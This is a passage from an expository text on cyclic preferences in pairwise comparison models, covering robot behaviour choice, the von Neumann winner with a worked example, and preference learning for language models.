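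Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, avoid this difficulty with a method that always finds the best fit. They limit the overall complexity of the table of log odds instead of fixing the length of the vectors. They tested the method on professional StarCraft II matches, where only 1.9 percent of the pairs among 1,958 players had ever met. It predicted 76.6 percent of new matches correctly, compared with 71.3 percent for Bradley-Terry. On tennis matches, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, with 65.8 percent against 65.2.

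Lee and Chen's error bound depends roughly on how many others each option has been compared with. The average StarCraft player had faced about 37 opponents, but each of the robot's 27 configurations can be compared with only 26 others. The saving in questions is therefore large for thousands of options and much smaller for 27. We can't conclude that a robot could learn a user's cycles from 1.9 percent of the 351 pairs, or seven questions.

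Lee and Chen also estimate that 70 percent of triples of StarCraft players violate transitivity. Most of these violations are not cycles, because with this many players, cycles can make up at most about a quarter of all triples. Lee and Chen also count a triple as a violation if, for example, a player finds it easier to beat the stronger of two opponents than the weaker one.

Even the two-number model may need too many answers from a single user. With the 18 configurations in the study by Shankar and colleagues, it has 36 numbers to learn. Each participant gave about 41 answers, which would be too few to estimate those numbers well because each answer shows only which option is better.

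As with RPC, the solution may be to learn from many people. A label-ranking version of the two-number model could make each configuration's vector depend on the user's features. It would need 54 functions, compared with RPC's 351 classifiers, and every answer about a configuration would help train its vector. Zhang and colleagues do something similar, using the user's prompt instead of personal features, but their options are texts rather than a fixed list.

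Known features of the options can also help explain a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* separates the part of a cyclic pattern that these features explain from the part they don't. Its real data are records of dominance among animals.

### Picking one option

Much of the software that chooses a robot's actions cannot represent a cycle. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, for example, proposes a design that gives each action a relevance score for the user and ranks the actions by score. A robot that keeps the whole preference matrix can choose in other ways.

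Voting picks A in the cup example, with a score of 1.3 against 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C. Counting pairwise wins gives a three-way tie, because each option wins once. If the robot has to pick one option and stick to it, A is a reasonable choice, because the user prefers C to A with probability only 0.6. The user prefers A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.8.

But under both rules, adding a copy of an existing option can change the winner, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out. Suppose that in C the robot can hold the cup out with either hand and the user doesn't care which, but the program lists these as two options. A and B now tie with 1.7 votes each. With three such versions of C, B wins by 2.5 votes to 2.1, although the user prefers A to B with probability 0.9. If the robot counts wins instead, B already wins with two versions.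 This could happen in practice, because a list of 27 configurations may well contain several that a user can hardly tell apart.

### Asking again

The three probabilities are predictions about people with certain features, so this user's preferences may not be cyclic. Asking the user about all three pairs would take just over two minutes at the pace in Shankar and colleagues' study. The triangle condition implies that, if the predictions are correct, at least 30 percent of such users would give cyclic answers, so the questions would produce a ranking for at most 70 percent.

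The robot doesn't need to ask every time the data don't fit a utility function. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) describes a statistical test for a cyclic part in people's answers, and notes that a cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. In the cup example, the best-fitting scores favour A over C by 0.92 in log odds, but the cyclic part favours C by 1.33, so C beats A. If the cyclic part were only 0.5, A would still beat both of the others and the robot could choose A.

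If the user's answers form a cycle, the robot can offer all three options at once, because a person can choose one of three even when their pairwise preferences are cyclic. The choice may change from day to day, but the robot only needs the current choice to place this cup.

### The von Neumann winner

When the robot can't ask, or asking each time would be a nuisance, it can choose at random. Dudík and colleagues propose using probabilities such that no single option beats the random choice more than half the time. They call this set of probabilities the von Neumann winner.

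In the cup example, A leads B by 0.4 over an even chance, B leads C by 0.3, and C leads A by 0.1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the robot chooses A, B and C. The random choice does at least as well as each option if

- against A: 0.1c − 0.4b ≥ 0
- against B: 0.4a − 0.3c ≥ 0
- against C: 0.3b − 0.1a ≥ 0

The first condition requires c to be at least 4b. The second then requires a to be at least 3b, and the third requires a to be at most 3b, so a = 3b and c = 4b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the robot chooses A with probability 3/8, B with probability 1/8 and C with probability 1/2.

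The table shows how likely the user is to prefer a given alternative to the robot's choice. If the two are the same, the probability is set to one half.

| The robot chooses | User prefers A | User prefers B | User prefers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| always B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| always C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A 3/8, B 1/8, C 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C comes last in the voting, but the robot chooses it most often. Only C beats A, and it does so narrowly, while B loses to A heavily. The robot therefore has to choose C four times for every time it chooses B to make up for B's losses to A.

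A von Neumann winner exists for every preference matrix. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly pick an option, and the player whose option the user prefers wins. The game is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage if both play as well as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a way of randomising that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. If one option beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always chooses it. Copies of an option make no difference, because two versions of C would share its probability of 1/2.

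The robot would probably not have to switch among many behaviours. Dudík and colleagues calculated the von Neumann winner for more than a million preference matrices, which used simulated clicks to compare methods of ranking web pages. The winner never mixed more than five options, and in the vast majority of cases it used one or three.

But the robot's choice probabilities can change abruptly. If P(C over A) were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the robot would choose C about 56 percent of the time. At 0.49, A would beat both others and the robot would never choose C. A classifier can easily be wrong by 0.02, so the exact proportions mean little when a comparison is this close. In that case the robot might as well always choose A, since the user would prefer C to A with a probability of only 0.51.

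### Would a user accept a robot that randomises?

The von Neumann winner protects against an opponent who knows the robot's probabilities and picks the best reply, but a user is not an opponent. If someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, they would have liked another option better than whatever the robot does with the cup. This is still true if the robot randomises, which only ensures that no fixed choice would have been better on average.

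The rule also doesn't account for how people feel about unpredictability. A person with limited reach may want to know where the cup will be, and a person who startles easily may not want a robot whose speed varies. Variety is easier to accept in entertainment, where the robot Mini already chooses partly at random.

The robot could instead follow a fixed rotation, since the user isn't trying to outguess it. Out of every eight cups, it would put three on the table, put one on the tray, and hold out four. The average result is the same, and the user could learn the order or see it on a screen.

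In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), people compared ways of driving a simulated car on criteria such as safety and aggressiveness. A randomised policy that took the separate criteria into account did better in people's overall preferences than the von Neumann winner. So it may help to ask users why they prefer an option, not just which one. But comparing driving policies in a study is different from depending on a robot whose behaviour changes from day to day.

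### The same problem in training language models

Developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of responses, and usually fit a Bradley-Terry model first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this model forces the combined preferences of many people into a single ranking. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the chatbot towards the equilibrium of a game like the one above, with chatbots as the options. Randomising is less of an obstacle here, because a chatbot already generates its responses partly at random.

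Zhang and colleagues trained some chatbots with their general preference model and others with Bradley-Terry, then compared their win rates against a reference chatbot. The general preference chatbots had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry chatbots in 10 of the 12. The benefit of allowing for cycles is therefore uncertain even where data are plentiful.

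*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead treats cycles mainly as inconsistencies in the data. Its program looks for comparisons that contradict a model trained to agree with human judgments, then corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it would also remove cycles that reflect real preferences.

Language models' choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as a mixture of several transitive orderings. If a robot user's cycles have the same origin, the robot should find out which ordering applies at the moment, for example by asking whether the user is tired or in pain, rather than randomise or correct the answers.
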